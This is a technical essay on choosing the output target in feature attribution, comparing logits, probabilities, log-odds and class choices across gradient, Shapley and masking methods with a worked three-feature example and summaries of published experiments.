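# Choosing What to Explain: The Output Target in Feature Attribution

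## Why a feature attribution explains a single number

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a machine learning model by giving each part of the input a score. These parts, called features, can be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the entries in a patient's record, and each score represents how much that feature contributed to the output. Developers use the scores to debug models, and doctors might use them too. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from an image, where the scores show which part of the image led to the prediction.

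Most models return many numbers at once. An image classifier with a thousand categories returns a thousand scores, and an attribution accounts for one of them. Definitions in the literature include this restriction to one output, though often in passing. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) defines attribution as assigning each input variable its contribution to "a chosen model output". *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines it for "a specific target neuron", which in classification is usually the output for the correct class.

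The choice of output changes the explanation. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran a standard image classifier on a photograph of two birds, and it returned 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". They then computed a heat map for each category. The maps differ even though the model and photograph are the same, and in the map for "person" most of the evidence comes from the bird on the left.

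A model small enough to work out by hand behaves the same way. Take an input with three features, x = (1, 2, 1), and a model that computes two weighted sums of them, the first with weights (2, 0, 1) and the second with weights (−1, 1, 1). Its outputs are 3 and 2. These could be the logits of two classes, which are the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Multiplying each weight by its feature splits the outputs exactly: 3 = 2 + 0 + 1, and 2 = −1 + 2 + 1. Feature 1 contributes most to the first output, and feature 2 contributes nothing. In the second output, feature 2 contributes most and feature 1 lowers the total. Which feature mattered most therefore depends on which output is being explained.

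### Where the number enters each method

The simplest methods use the gradient, a list of how fast an output changes with each feature. Each output has its own gradient, and in a model with several outputs, these gradients are the rows of the Jacobian matrix. In the example, the Jacobian is the table of weights, with rows (2, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). A user who wants one score per feature has to pick a row or combine the rows.

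*Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the value of its feature. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the idea to linear models, whose users have long inspected the product of each coefficient and its feature value. The method can fail badly when the output flattens out. Their example is a function of one variable, x, that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets a score of zero, although it is responsible for the whole rise.

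Integrated Gradients, the method they propose instead, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline x′ (a reference input such as a black image) to the actual input. For a function g that returns one number, feature i gets

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the flat example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise. Here too, g must return a single number because the integrand is one row of a Jacobian.

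Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are features, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Adding feature i to S changes the payoff by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and the Shapley value averages that change over all the orders in which features could be added. Computing v(S) also requires a definition of "absent". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, handle absent features by taking an expected output. For a linear model with independent features, the resulting SHAP value is the feature's weight times the feature's value minus its average, that is, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]). The same averaging could be applied to a payoff with several components, but it would give a separate set of Shapley values for each component, and the user would still have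 to choose which set to use.

Masking methods hide parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion, for example, replaces a patch with a neutral value and uses the drop in the output as the patch's score. These changes are easy to rank only when the output is a single number. In the example, setting feature 1 to zero moves the outputs from (3, 2) to (1, 3), while setting feature 2 to zero instead moves them to (3, 0). Comparing the lengths of these changes, √5 and 2, would rank feature 1 higher, but length is itself a single number chosen for the comparison.

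RISE, the method Petsiuk and colleagues used to make the two bird maps, multiplies the image by many random masks and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that keep it, without any subtraction. The scores can still rank pixels only because each masked image yields one confidence value.

The table gives the results for the example, with zero as the baseline and as the replacement for hidden features. In the RISE row, each feature has a 50% chance of staying visible.

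| Method | First output (3) | Second output (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 0, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0, 1) | (−1, 2, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 0, 1) | (−1, 2, 1) |
| Shapley values | (2, 0, 1) | (−1, 2, 1) |
| Occlusion | (2, 0, 1) | (−1, 2, 1) |
| RISE | (2.5, 1.5, 2) | (0.5, 2, 1.5) |

Four of the rows agree because the model is linear, but the same methods can give different results on other models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂). With a zero baseline and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". In the table, however, switching columns changes the top feature under nearly every method (under the plain gradient, features 2 and 3 tie for the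 second output), while switching rows mostly does not.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) brings 26 methods that work by removing features, including SHAP, RISE and occlusion, under one framework. Each method relies on a function that assigns a single real number to each subset of features. That number could be a class score, the model's loss on a known label, or the activity of a unit in a hidden layer. The paper reports that for models with many classes, methods often use the output for the class of interest.

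### The target function

All these methods except the plain gradient and gradient times input run the model on inputs other than x, either points along a path or copies of x with some features missing. Even a gradient depends on how the output behaves very close to x. The user therefore needs a rule that returns a number for any input, not just a number at x. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls such a rule an explanation target function, or target function, and defines an attribution method as something that takes a target function and an input and returns one score per feature. The target is the function's value at the input being explained.

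The first example is the probability of the predicted class. The rule finds the winning class once, at the original input, and follows that class on every altered input. In the three-feature example, the first output wins at x, 3 to 2. Setting feature 1 to zero changes the outputs to (1, 3), so the second output wins. If the target stays with the first output, it falls from 3 to 1 and feature 1 scores 2. If the target is instead whichever output is largest, it is 3 both times and feature 1 scores zero, even though removing it reversed the decision. The two rules are therefore different target functions, although both return 3 at x.

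Choosing the target is separate from the other decisions that shape an attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort methods by five of these decisions, including the baseline, the path between baseline and input, and the way of hiding features. The baseline alone can change the scores a lot. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0). The choice of target is not among the five. Sarpong and Commey define the model as a function with one output, which for a classifier is the score of some class c, so c has to be chosen first.

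### Completeness and linearity

Completeness is one of two properties of attribution methods that matter when choosing a target. It means that the scores add up to the target at x minus a baseline value. For Integrated Gradients, the baseline value is the target at the baseline input, and for SHAP it is the expected prediction. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of the scores their meaning. A score of 2 then means two units of the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this clearly desirable when people use the output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and not only to pick the top label.

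Plain gradients and RISE lack completeness. In the table, the RISE scores sum to 6 and 4 where the outputs are 3 and 2, and feature 2 gets a score of 1.5 for an output that ignores it. The average output over all masks is also 1.5, so a RISE score is meaningful only in comparison with the others. Sarpong and Commey grant completeness to gradient times input only when the model is linear. This is slightly too strict, because the scores also add up for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero, as long as the network has no bias terms. When a method is complete, it is complete for every target, so completeness can't help a user choose between targets. For example, the scores (2, 0, 1) sum correctly to 3 for one target, and (−1, 2, 1) sum correctly to 2 for the other.

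The second property is linearity in the target. If g₁ and g₂ are two target functions and a and b are constants, the scores for a·g₁ + b·g₂ equal a times the scores for g₁ plus b times the scores for g₂. Sundararajan and colleagues state this property for two networks combined into a third, but it also applies to two outputs of one network. In the example, the outputs sum to 5, and this sum has weights (1, 1, 2) on the inputs. Gradient times input gives it the scores (1, 2, 2), which equal the scores for the two separate outputs added together, (2, 0, 1) plus (−1, 2, 1).

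The practical benefit is speed. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, point out that scoring every output separately and then combining the results takes a lot of computation when there are many outputs, whereas a linear method can run once on the combined target. This works only if the weights stay fixed while the method alters the input, because linearity requires constant weights.

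Signed gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, occlusion and RISE are all linear in the target, provided the baseline and the masks stay the same. Several routine steps destroy the property:

- **Absolute values.** Many gradient heat maps show the size of each slope and drop its sign. In the example the absolute slopes of the two outputs add up to (3, 1, 2), with feature 1 on top. The slopes of the summed output are (1, 1, 2), with feature 3 on top. The opposite signs on feature 1 should have partly cancelled, and the absolute value prevented it. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, comes in both forms. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, so linearity survives, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.
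- **The ReLU in Grad-CAM.** Grad-CAM makes coarse heat maps for image classifiers. It weights the feature maps of a late layer by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up and sets every negative value to zero. Doing the same to the gradient-times-input scores in the example gives feature 1 a total of 2 when the clipping comes before the addition and 1 when it comes after.
- **Rescaling.** Stretching each heat map so that its largest value is 1 erases the difference between an output with strong evidence and one with weak evidence, and the maps no longer add.

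Taking absolute values or clipping is still acceptable for display, but a user who wants to combine outputs should combine the signed scores first and apply these steps at the end.

### The choice in software

In code, the choice is usually a function argument. Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, calls it `target`, and according to Captum's *FAQ*, it selects a single scalar value for each example. A model that returns only one number per example needs no target. For a classifier with three classes, the user passes 0, 1 or 2, or a list with a different class for each example. If the output has more dimensions, the user passes a tuple of indices that identifies one entry. An index cannot select a sum of outputs, so the user has to write that target function by hand, wrapping the model in a function that adds the outputs and passing the wrapper to Captum.

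Other libraries also let users choose the output to explain, but through different arguments. Alibi accepts a `target_fn`, a scalar function applied to the model's predictions. DEEL's documentation page *Integrated Gradients* specifies a vector that marks the output to explain, with "only one output at a time".

The libraries cannot check whether the chosen index makes sense. The usage guide Captum's *Integrated Gradients* explains class 5 of a toy classifier and calls that class arbitrary. This is harmless in a toy, but the same call also runs on a model whose output at index 5 is meaningless, and it returns scores that look just as orderly. The reference page Captum's *Integrated Gradients* describes an error check that compares the sum of the scores with the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. This check can reveal a poor approximation of the integral, but not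 a badly chosen target.

### Outputs with names and outputs without

Choosing which output to explain is easier when the user knows what the outputs mean. Often a label is enough to decide. Lin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that looks for bone abnormalities in X-ray images. The user wants to know about abnormality and one output is labeled "abnormal", so the attribution explains the probability of that class.

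In other cases, a model has multiple named outputs, and more than one could reasonably be explained. Crabbé and van der Schaar sketch an idealised model for prostate cancer with two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and the probability of death without it. A doctor might want an explanation of either one, or of the difference between them, which represents the treatment's effect. Text generation is a similar case with many more outputs, since every word the model could produce has its own named score at every step.

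Sometimes none of a model's outputs has a name. An encoder is a model, or part of one, that maps an input to a representation, a vector that other programs use to search, cluster or classify. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that each axis of an ordinary classifier's output space is a labelled quantity the user knows, while the axes of an encoder's latent space correspond to no labelled quantity. Suppose the outputs 3 and 2 in the example are the two coordinates of such a representation. Then (2, 0, 1) and (−1, 2, 1) are both still correct attributions, but the user has no reason to look at one rather than the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead build the target from an inner product between the representation of the original input and that of the altered one.

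## Choosing the class: the true label, the predicted label or another class

The class label specifies which position in the model's output vector is the target. If "zebra" is class 7, the target is output 7. The label is commonly either the true label, which comes from the person who annotated the data, or the predicted label, which is the class with the highest score. Crabbé and van der Schaar name both as typical choices, provided the true label is known.

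The methods accept any class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early paper on gradient heat maps, defines the map for an image and any class c. Its illustrations show maps for the highest-scoring class on randomly selected test images. When the model is right, the true and predicted labels are the same, so choosing between them matters only when the model makes a mistake.

### A misclassified input

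The three-feature model from the previous section predicts class 1 for x = (1, 2, 1). Suppose the true label is class 2. The gradient-times-input scores are (2, 0, 1) for class 1 and (−1, 2, 1) for class 2.

A user who wants to know why the model gave its answer should explain the predicted class. Feature 1 contributed two of the three units, and feature 2 contributed none.

Explaining the true class instead shows what evidence the model had for the right answer. Here, feature 2 added two units to the model's output for class 2, but feature 1 took one away. If all the attribution scores for class 2 had been close to zero, the model would have found almost no evidence for the right class in the input. A developer might then collect more examples of class 2, which would be less useful when the model has the evidence but something else outweighs it.

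Neither set of scores explains the mistake on its own. Feature 1 raises the output for the wrong class by 2 and lowers the output for the right class by 1, and it is the only feature that favours the wrong class. A user can see this by reading the two sets together or by explaining the difference between the two outputs, which the next section covers.

The appendix of *Cluster Paths* (2025) applies four attribution methods to a network's predictions on four photographs of faces. The maps mostly highlight hair in the two pictures the network classified correctly, but eyes, noses and mouths in the two it got wrong. That could be a clue to the cause of the errors, although four pictures are too few to establish a pattern. Maps for the true class could show whether the hair in the misclassified pictures also supported the correct class.

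### Deployment and near ties

When a hospital runs a classifier on a new X-ray, the true label is not yet known, so an explanation for the doctor usually has to be for the predicted label. The true label may become available later, for example from a biopsy, and developers can then examine the model's mistakes. Before deployment, they can compare the maps for both labels on a validation set. If they look only at maps for the true label, they won't see the maps that users will get when the model is wrong.

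Explaining only the predicted label also has a weakness, because it leaves out the runner-up. If feature 2 in the example changes from 2 to 2.9, the outputs become 3 and 2.9, which the softmax turns into about 52% and 48%. Class 1 still wins, and its scores are still (2, 0, 1). Raising feature 2 slightly more, to 3.1, makes class 2 win and changes the scores to (−1, 3.1, 1), even though feature 2 had a score of zero just before the switch.

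That zero was correct, since feature 2 has no effect on class 1. But a user who sees only this explanation doesn't learn that another class was close or what supported it. Showing the scores of the leading classes, with an attribution for each close competitor, fixes this and takes little extra work. The guide to the OpenVINO toolkit goes through typical cases on a dataset of dog breeds, including one where two classes have similarly high confidence and different maps.

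When two labels have close scores, the image may contain two things, or the model may be unsure what to call one thing. *Peter Parker or Spiderman?* (2024) presents a method that distinguishes these cases by checking whether the labels depend on the same segments of the image. In a test image of a spider and a bee, the method finds that "garden spider" and "bee" depend on different segments, while "garden spider" and "barn spider" depend on overlapping ones. Different segments don't guarantee that both objects are present, though. In another image, the method reported separate evidence for "moving van" even though the image contained none.

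### Choosing another class on purpose

Users can also explain a class that is neither the true label nor the predicted one. A doctor who suspects a disease the model ranked third can ask what in the scan counted for or against it. This attribution is as valid as one for the predicted class, but the user should see the class's score next to the map, because even a class with a probability of 0.1% can produce a clear-looking map.

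Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, give another reason to look beyond an image's own class, which is that models sometimes rely on the absence of a concept. To tell an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel, for example, a network can use the lack of spaniel features as well as the presence of setter features. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative weight on the concept and some other source of positive activation.

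The three-feature model already does this, because class 2 has a weight of −1 on feature 1. For the input (0, 2, 1), where feature 1 is missing, the outputs are 1 and 3, so the model predicts class 2. Gradient times input gives the scores (0, 2, 1) for class 2. Feature 1 scores zero even though its absence helps class 2, whose output would fall from 3 to 2 if feature 1 were set to 1.

If we treat the original input (1, 2, 1) as a correctly classified member of class 1 and explain class 2 on it, the scores are (−1, 2, 1). The −1 means that feature 1 counts against class 2. In this approach, which Hesse and colleagues call non-target attribution, the user explains a class on inputs that belong to other classes and looks for negative scores. With only two classes, this means explaining the other class on the same image. The signs have to stay, since an absolute value would make the −1 look like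 support.

The missing feature scored zero because the baseline was also zero. If feature 1 had an average of 0.5, its SHAP value for class 2 would be −1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.5, which credits the feature's absence. This works when a feature has its own column in a table, but a missing spaniel snout could have been anywhere in the photograph, so no particular pixel represents it.

### Experiments on absent concepts

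Hesse and colleagues' simplest trained example was a small network that separated images with one green pixel from images with none. The output for "no green pixel" had a negative connection to green and a positive one to the other colours. For this output, Integrated Gradients highlighted only the pixels of other colours in an image without green. In an image with a green pixel, that pixel received a negative score.

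They then tested whether large image classifiers encode absences. For each channel (a learned feature detector) in a network's last layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch chosen from those that activate the channel least. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The suppression was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19 and for 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50.

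This is good evidence that the channels respond negatively to some patterns, but the patches were the most suppressive ones available, so we can infer little about ordinary images from the size of the drop. Patches chosen to suppress the most important channel changed 84% of ResNet-50's correct predictions, against 8% for random patches, but such patches can also add evidence for another class. When Hesse and colleagues prevented every activation from rising, so that only suppression remained, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. They consider this a conservative estimate because they targeted one channel per image.

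The most practical experiment used photographs of skin lesions. In the original dataset, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions, and a model can learn to use them as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues strengthened this association by putting a patch in every benign training image and in no malignant one. A known remedy penalises the model during training when the patch contributes to the score of the true class, here "benign". Their version also penalises the patch's contribution to the "malignant" score for the same image. The table gives the average accuracy on three versions of the test set.

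| Penalty during training | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| On "benign" only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| On "benign" and "malignant" | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

With a penalty on "benign" only, the model could still treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. It recognised 17% of malignant lesions with patches, and the second penalty raised this to 43%. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias, since its accuracy of 0.81 matches that of a model trained without the bias. This seems too strong, because the same model recognises 88% of malignant lesions without patches, so adding a patch still makes it miss many more.

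Non-target attribution roughly doubled the computation in this experiment, and the amount grows with the number of classes. Hesse and colleagues suggest first finding images that strongly suppress a channel and explaining only those. On ResNet-50, the average negative attribution was 178 for such images and 112 for random ones. The value for random images is high partly because Integrated Gradients is noisy. Hesse and colleagues also warn that a negative score does not prove on its own that the model uses the absence of a feature.

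### When maps for different classes look alike

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that changing the class often doesn't change the map, in which case the choice of class makes no difference. In her example, the attention maps of one dog photograph for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. She also argues that heat maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class, and that knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't tell the user what the network does with it.

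Rudin also criticises papers that show maps only for the correct label. If every class produces the same map, the map for the correct label will look sensible even when the model is always wrong. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends using models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

Later measurements support her more for some methods than for others. In *Now you see me!* (2025), Walter, Vreeken and Fischer arranged four images in a grid and measured what share of each class's attribution fell on the correct image. A method that ignored the class would average 0.25. On ResNet-50, Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals, scored 0.35. Integrated Gradients scored 0.42 and Grad-CAM 0.72.

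Grad-CAM does worse when the competing labels apply to a single ordinary image. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared the top 5% of pixels for the two highest-ranked classes and tested whether the typical overlap was below half. Grad-CAM passed on one of four networks, and failed on that one too when they applied it to a different layer. Some overlap is reasonable when the top two classes are, for example, two breeds of dog, because both labels depend on the same animal. That reason doesn't apply to a husky and a flute, which are separate objects.

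Part of the similarity comes from how people draw the maps. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* takes the absolute value of each gradient, so a pixel that supports one class and counts against another can look equally important for both, whereas keeping the sign would show the difference.

Another reply is to compare classes while making the map. Walter and colleagues compute a map for each of several classes, apply a softmax across the classes at every pixel, and keep only the pixels where the chosen class has more than an equal share. The user can supply the classes, or take the most probable ones together with the least probable. In the grid test, this raised the score of Guided Backpropagation from 0.35 to 0.89 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.42 to 0.58. The test favoured the method because Walter and colleagues gave it the four classes in the grid. On ordinary photographs from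 the MS-COCO dataset, the average gain was only 0.04. A later version of the paper, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, reports improvements of up to a factor of two for 18 attribution methods on seven architectures.

Williamson and colleagues instead modify Grad-CAM by removing the part of a class's gradient shared with the three classes the model most often confuses with that class. The maps passed their overlap test on all four networks. But on VGG-19, hiding the highlighted pixels lowered the model's confidence by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.15 for two of the existing methods, so the pixels that separate two classes are not always the ones that most affect the model's confidence.

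These methods can make maps more specific to a class, but the maps still only show where the evidence is. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) shares Rudin's criticism of input heat maps and instead applies attribution to a hidden layer, then shows users image crops that illustrate the concepts found there.

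## Choosing the score: logit, probability, difference or weighted sum

For each class, a classifier produces a logit, a probability, and the logarithm of that probability, which training usually uses. A user can also subtract one class's logit from another's, or add several outputs. Any of these numbers could be the target, and they lead to different attributions. In the three-feature example, the logits are 3 and 2, which give class 1 a probability of 0.731.

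Users sometimes choose the score without noticing. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) points out that PyTorch classifiers usually come without a final softmax. A tool such as Captum then explains the logit, even when the user runs a method designed for probabilities. Users can catch this by checking what the model's last layer returns before they read the attributions.

### How the gradients are related

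Let zₖ be the logit of class k and pₖ its probability. For the target class t, the softmax gives pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ), so log pₜ = zₜ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ). Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the input features, we get

∇log pₜ = ∇zₜ − Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ

∇pₜ = pₜ × ∇log pₜ.

The logit's gradient, ∇zₜ, involves only class t. The gradients of the log-probability and the probability also subtract the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities. With two classes they simplify to ∇log p₁ = p₂(∇z₁ − ∇z₂) and ∇p₁ = p₁p₂(∇z₁ − ∇z₂), so both point in the same direction as the gradient of the logit difference, z₁ − z₂.

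The table shows how this affects the example. Integrated Gradients uses a baseline of zero, where both logits are 0 and both probabilities are 0.5.

| Target | Value | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | 3 | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Logit 1 minus logit 2 | 1 | (3, −2, 0) | (3, −2, 0) |
| Log-probability of class 1 | −0.313 | (0.807, −0.538, 0) | (1.140, −0.760, 0) |
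| Probability of class 1 | 0.731 | (0.590, −0.393, 0) | (0.693, −0.462, 0) |

Feature 3 adds 1 to both logits, so it gets credit in the first row but scores zero in the others, because raising both classes equally doesn't favor either one. Feature 2 supports only class 2, so it scores zero in the first row and counts against class 1 in the others.

The Integrated Gradients scores for the probability add up to 0.231, the rise from 0.5 to 0.731, so they can be read as percentage points. The gradient-times-input scores can't be read this way, because they add up to 0.197 rather than 0.231. The sums differ because the softmax makes the probability a nonlinear function of the features.

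At a single input, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability rank the features the same way, because the first is the second multiplied by the positive number pₜ. Since pₜ changes along a path, Integrated Gradients can rank the features differently for the two targets. Suppose feature A raises the difference between two logits from −8 to −2 over the first half of the path, and feature B raises it from −2 to 2 over the second half. The probability goes from 0.03% to 12% and then to 88%. Integrated Gradients gives A 0.12 and B 0.76 when the target is the probability, but A 5.87 and B 2.00 when the target is its logarithm. A scores higher with the logarithm because a change in the logarithm depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, and that ratio is larger for the rise from 0.03% to 12%.

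*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) compares maps for the probability and the log-probability on a photograph given to the image classifier VGG19. The maps barely differ under Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at one input, but they differ visibly under RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that follows a path from a baseline. This is only one image, but the algebra predicts the same result for any other.

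### The shift problem

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even when that amount varies with the input. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) uses this to show that logit gradients can take any form without changing the model's predictions.

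In the example, we can add five times feature 2 to both logits. They become 13 and 12, and class 1 still has a probability of 0.731. The two versions of the model give the same probabilities on every input. But the attribution for the class 1 logit changes from (2, 0, 1) to (2, 10, 1), which makes feature 2 look like the main reason for the prediction. The attributions for the difference, the log-probability and the probability do not change.

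The same thing works on a full-sized network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered VGG19 whose logit heat maps keep highlighting the upper left corner of the image, while its probability heat maps are unchanged.

Someone built that network deliberately, and it is less clear how often the problem arises without such intent. Lerma and Lucas warn that two training runs could produce models with the same probabilities but very different logit gradients. Ordinary training makes a large shift unlikely, at least in the last layer. The derivative of the usual loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the correct one, and these derivatives sum to zero over the classes. A step of plain gradient descent therefore doesn't change the sum of the classes' last-layer weights, and weight decay, a common addition that shrinks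 all weights, pulls this sum towards zero. Optimisers that rescale each weight separately, such as Adam, don't keep the sum exactly fixed. This may partly explain why logit heat maps often look sensible.

Srinivas and Fleuret instead treat a class's logit as a measure of how typical the input is of that class, and suggest that logit gradients look meaningful when this implicit model of the data is accurate. They tested this by training networks on the CIFAR-100 image dataset with an extra loss term that made the implicit model better or worse. The network with the better implicit model had cleaner gradients, which also identified irrelevant pixels more reliably, but its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a logit gradient mostly shows what makes an image look like a husky, and shows less about why the model chose "husky" over "wolf". They advise practitioners to avoid logit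 gradients altogether.

### Saturated probabilities

The main argument for logits is that probabilities flatten out. If we multiply every weight in the example by ten, the logits become 30 and 20, and class 1 has a probability of 0.99995. The evidence is ten times stronger, and the logit's scores grow tenfold, to (20, 0, 10). But gradient times input for the probability shrinks from (0.590, −0.393, 0) to about (0.0014, −0.0009, 0).

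The ranking of the features hasn't changed, so a heat map scaled to its own maximum would look the same as before. But comparing scores between inputs can mislead a user, because the model's most confident predictions get the smallest scores. Rounding can also make the computed gradient unreliable, since in single-precision arithmetic a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the winning logit leads by about 17. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge a similar weakness in the gradient of the loss, which is the log-probability's gradient with the sign reversed. This gradient is close to zero for confident predictions, so noise left over from training can dominate it.

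Switching to the log-probability therefore doesn't solve the problem for a winning class. It does help for a class with a very low predicted probability, because the probability's gradient vanishes there but the log-probability's doesn't.

Integrating along a path also avoids this problem, because the path crosses the region where the probability is still changing. In the enlarged example, applying Integrated Gradients to the probability gives attribution scores of (1.5, −1.0, 0), which add up to the rise in probability from 0.5 to almost 1. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend logits for Grad-CAM and similar methods that use the gradient at one point, and probabilities for path methods.

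The difference between the two logits avoids both problems. It doesn't saturate, and a shift common to both logits cancels out. In the enlarged example, its scores are (30, −20, 0). In a binary classifier with only one output, the single logit already plays the role of this difference.

### Subtracting the other classes

Explaining a difference also changes the question from "Why P?" to "Why P, rather than Q?", a distinction made in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020). Wang and Wang argue that people who ask about a classification usually mean the second question. Someone might want to know why a model didn't label a photograph of apple pie as bread pudding, but is unlikely to ask why it didn't choose Greek salad.

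If the user has a particular competitor in mind, the target is the difference between the two logits. With many classes and no obvious competitor, the user can subtract one of several quantities. *DiffGradCAM* (2025), which applies the idea to Grad-CAM, considers the average of the other logits, the largest of them, and their log-sum-exp, log Σ exp(zₛ) over all classes s other than t.

In Wang and Wang's maps for a classifier of 200 bird species, subtracting the average of the other classes' logits gave almost the same result as using the plain logit. The zero sum discussed above would explain this. If the weights of all the classes add up to roughly zero, the average of the other 199 is roughly a small negative multiple of the target's own weights, so subtracting it only rescales the map.

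Subtracting the largest competing logit gives a clear comparison between two classes but ignores the other classes. The maps for the two leading classes are exact opposites. Wang and Wang show a photograph in which the bird's head supported the leading class, "groove-billed ani", but supported the third-placed "shiny cowbird" even more. The map made by subtracting only the largest competitor did not show this. With a path or masking method, the user must also decide whether to keep the original runner-up or find the largest competitor again for each altered input.

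Wang and Wang instead subtract a weighted average of the competitors' attributions, with weights from a softmax over the competitors alone. Competitors with logits of 2 and 1.9 would get weights of about 52% and 48%, so neither is ignored in a near tie for second place. Wang and Wang prove that, for gradient methods, this gives the same map as explaining the probability, up to scale, so one run is enough. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for Grad-CAM before its final ReLU. The probability map is a weighted sum of the differences between the target's logit map and each other class's logit map, so a region that supports several likely classes tends to cancel out.

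Subtracting the log-sum-exp of the other classes' logits from zₜ gives log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)), the log-odds of the class. The gradient of the log-odds equals Wang and Wang's weighted contrast. At a single input, it ranks features in the same order as the gradient of the probability, but without the factor pₜ(1 − pₜ) that shrinks the latter. This makes the log-odds a better default than the logit or the probability for the question "why this class and not any other?"

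### What the comparisons found

Wang and Wang tested the targets on photographs where the second most likely class had a probability above 10%. They computed Grad-CAM maps for the logit and for the probability, kept only the pixels that supported the class or only those that counted against it, and blurred the rest. For the bird classifier, the table gives the average probability of the class relative to the other top-two class.

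| Class | Pixels kept | Original image | Logit map | Probability map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Supporting | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 |
| Most likely | Opposing | 0.710 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Second | Supporting | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Second | Opposing | 0.290 | 0.418 | 0.137 |

For the second class, the logit map did no better than chance at separating supporting pixels from opposing ones. Keeping the pixels it marked as supporting raised the class to 0.406, and keeping those it marked as opposing raised it to 0.418. Both classes are birds, and the logit maps mostly highlighted the bird.

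A model misclassified a photograph of a black-footed albatross, giving "northern fulmar" a probability of 73% and "black-footed albatross" 22%. Blurring the pixels that the logit map marked as counting against "albatross" should have helped that class, but its probability fell to 1%. Blurring the pixels that the probability map marked as counting against "albatross" raised its probability from 22% to 84%.

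Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the bird experiment and got similar numbers, for example 0.461 and 0.759 where the table has 0.406 and 0.776. They also tried another variant of Grad-CAM, with much the same outcome. But their heat maps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, presumably because the original paper doesn't describe how its maps were drawn.

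Even so, the test is biased towards the probability, because the relative probability of two classes depends only on the difference between their logits, which is close to what the probability map explains when those two classes dominate. A second experiment has the same weakness. Small changes to the image along the gradient of the probability raised the probability and the accuracy most, and changes along the gradient of the logit raised the logit, as expected. These results show that the two targets explain different things, and that the logit is the wrong one for explaining a decision between similar classes.

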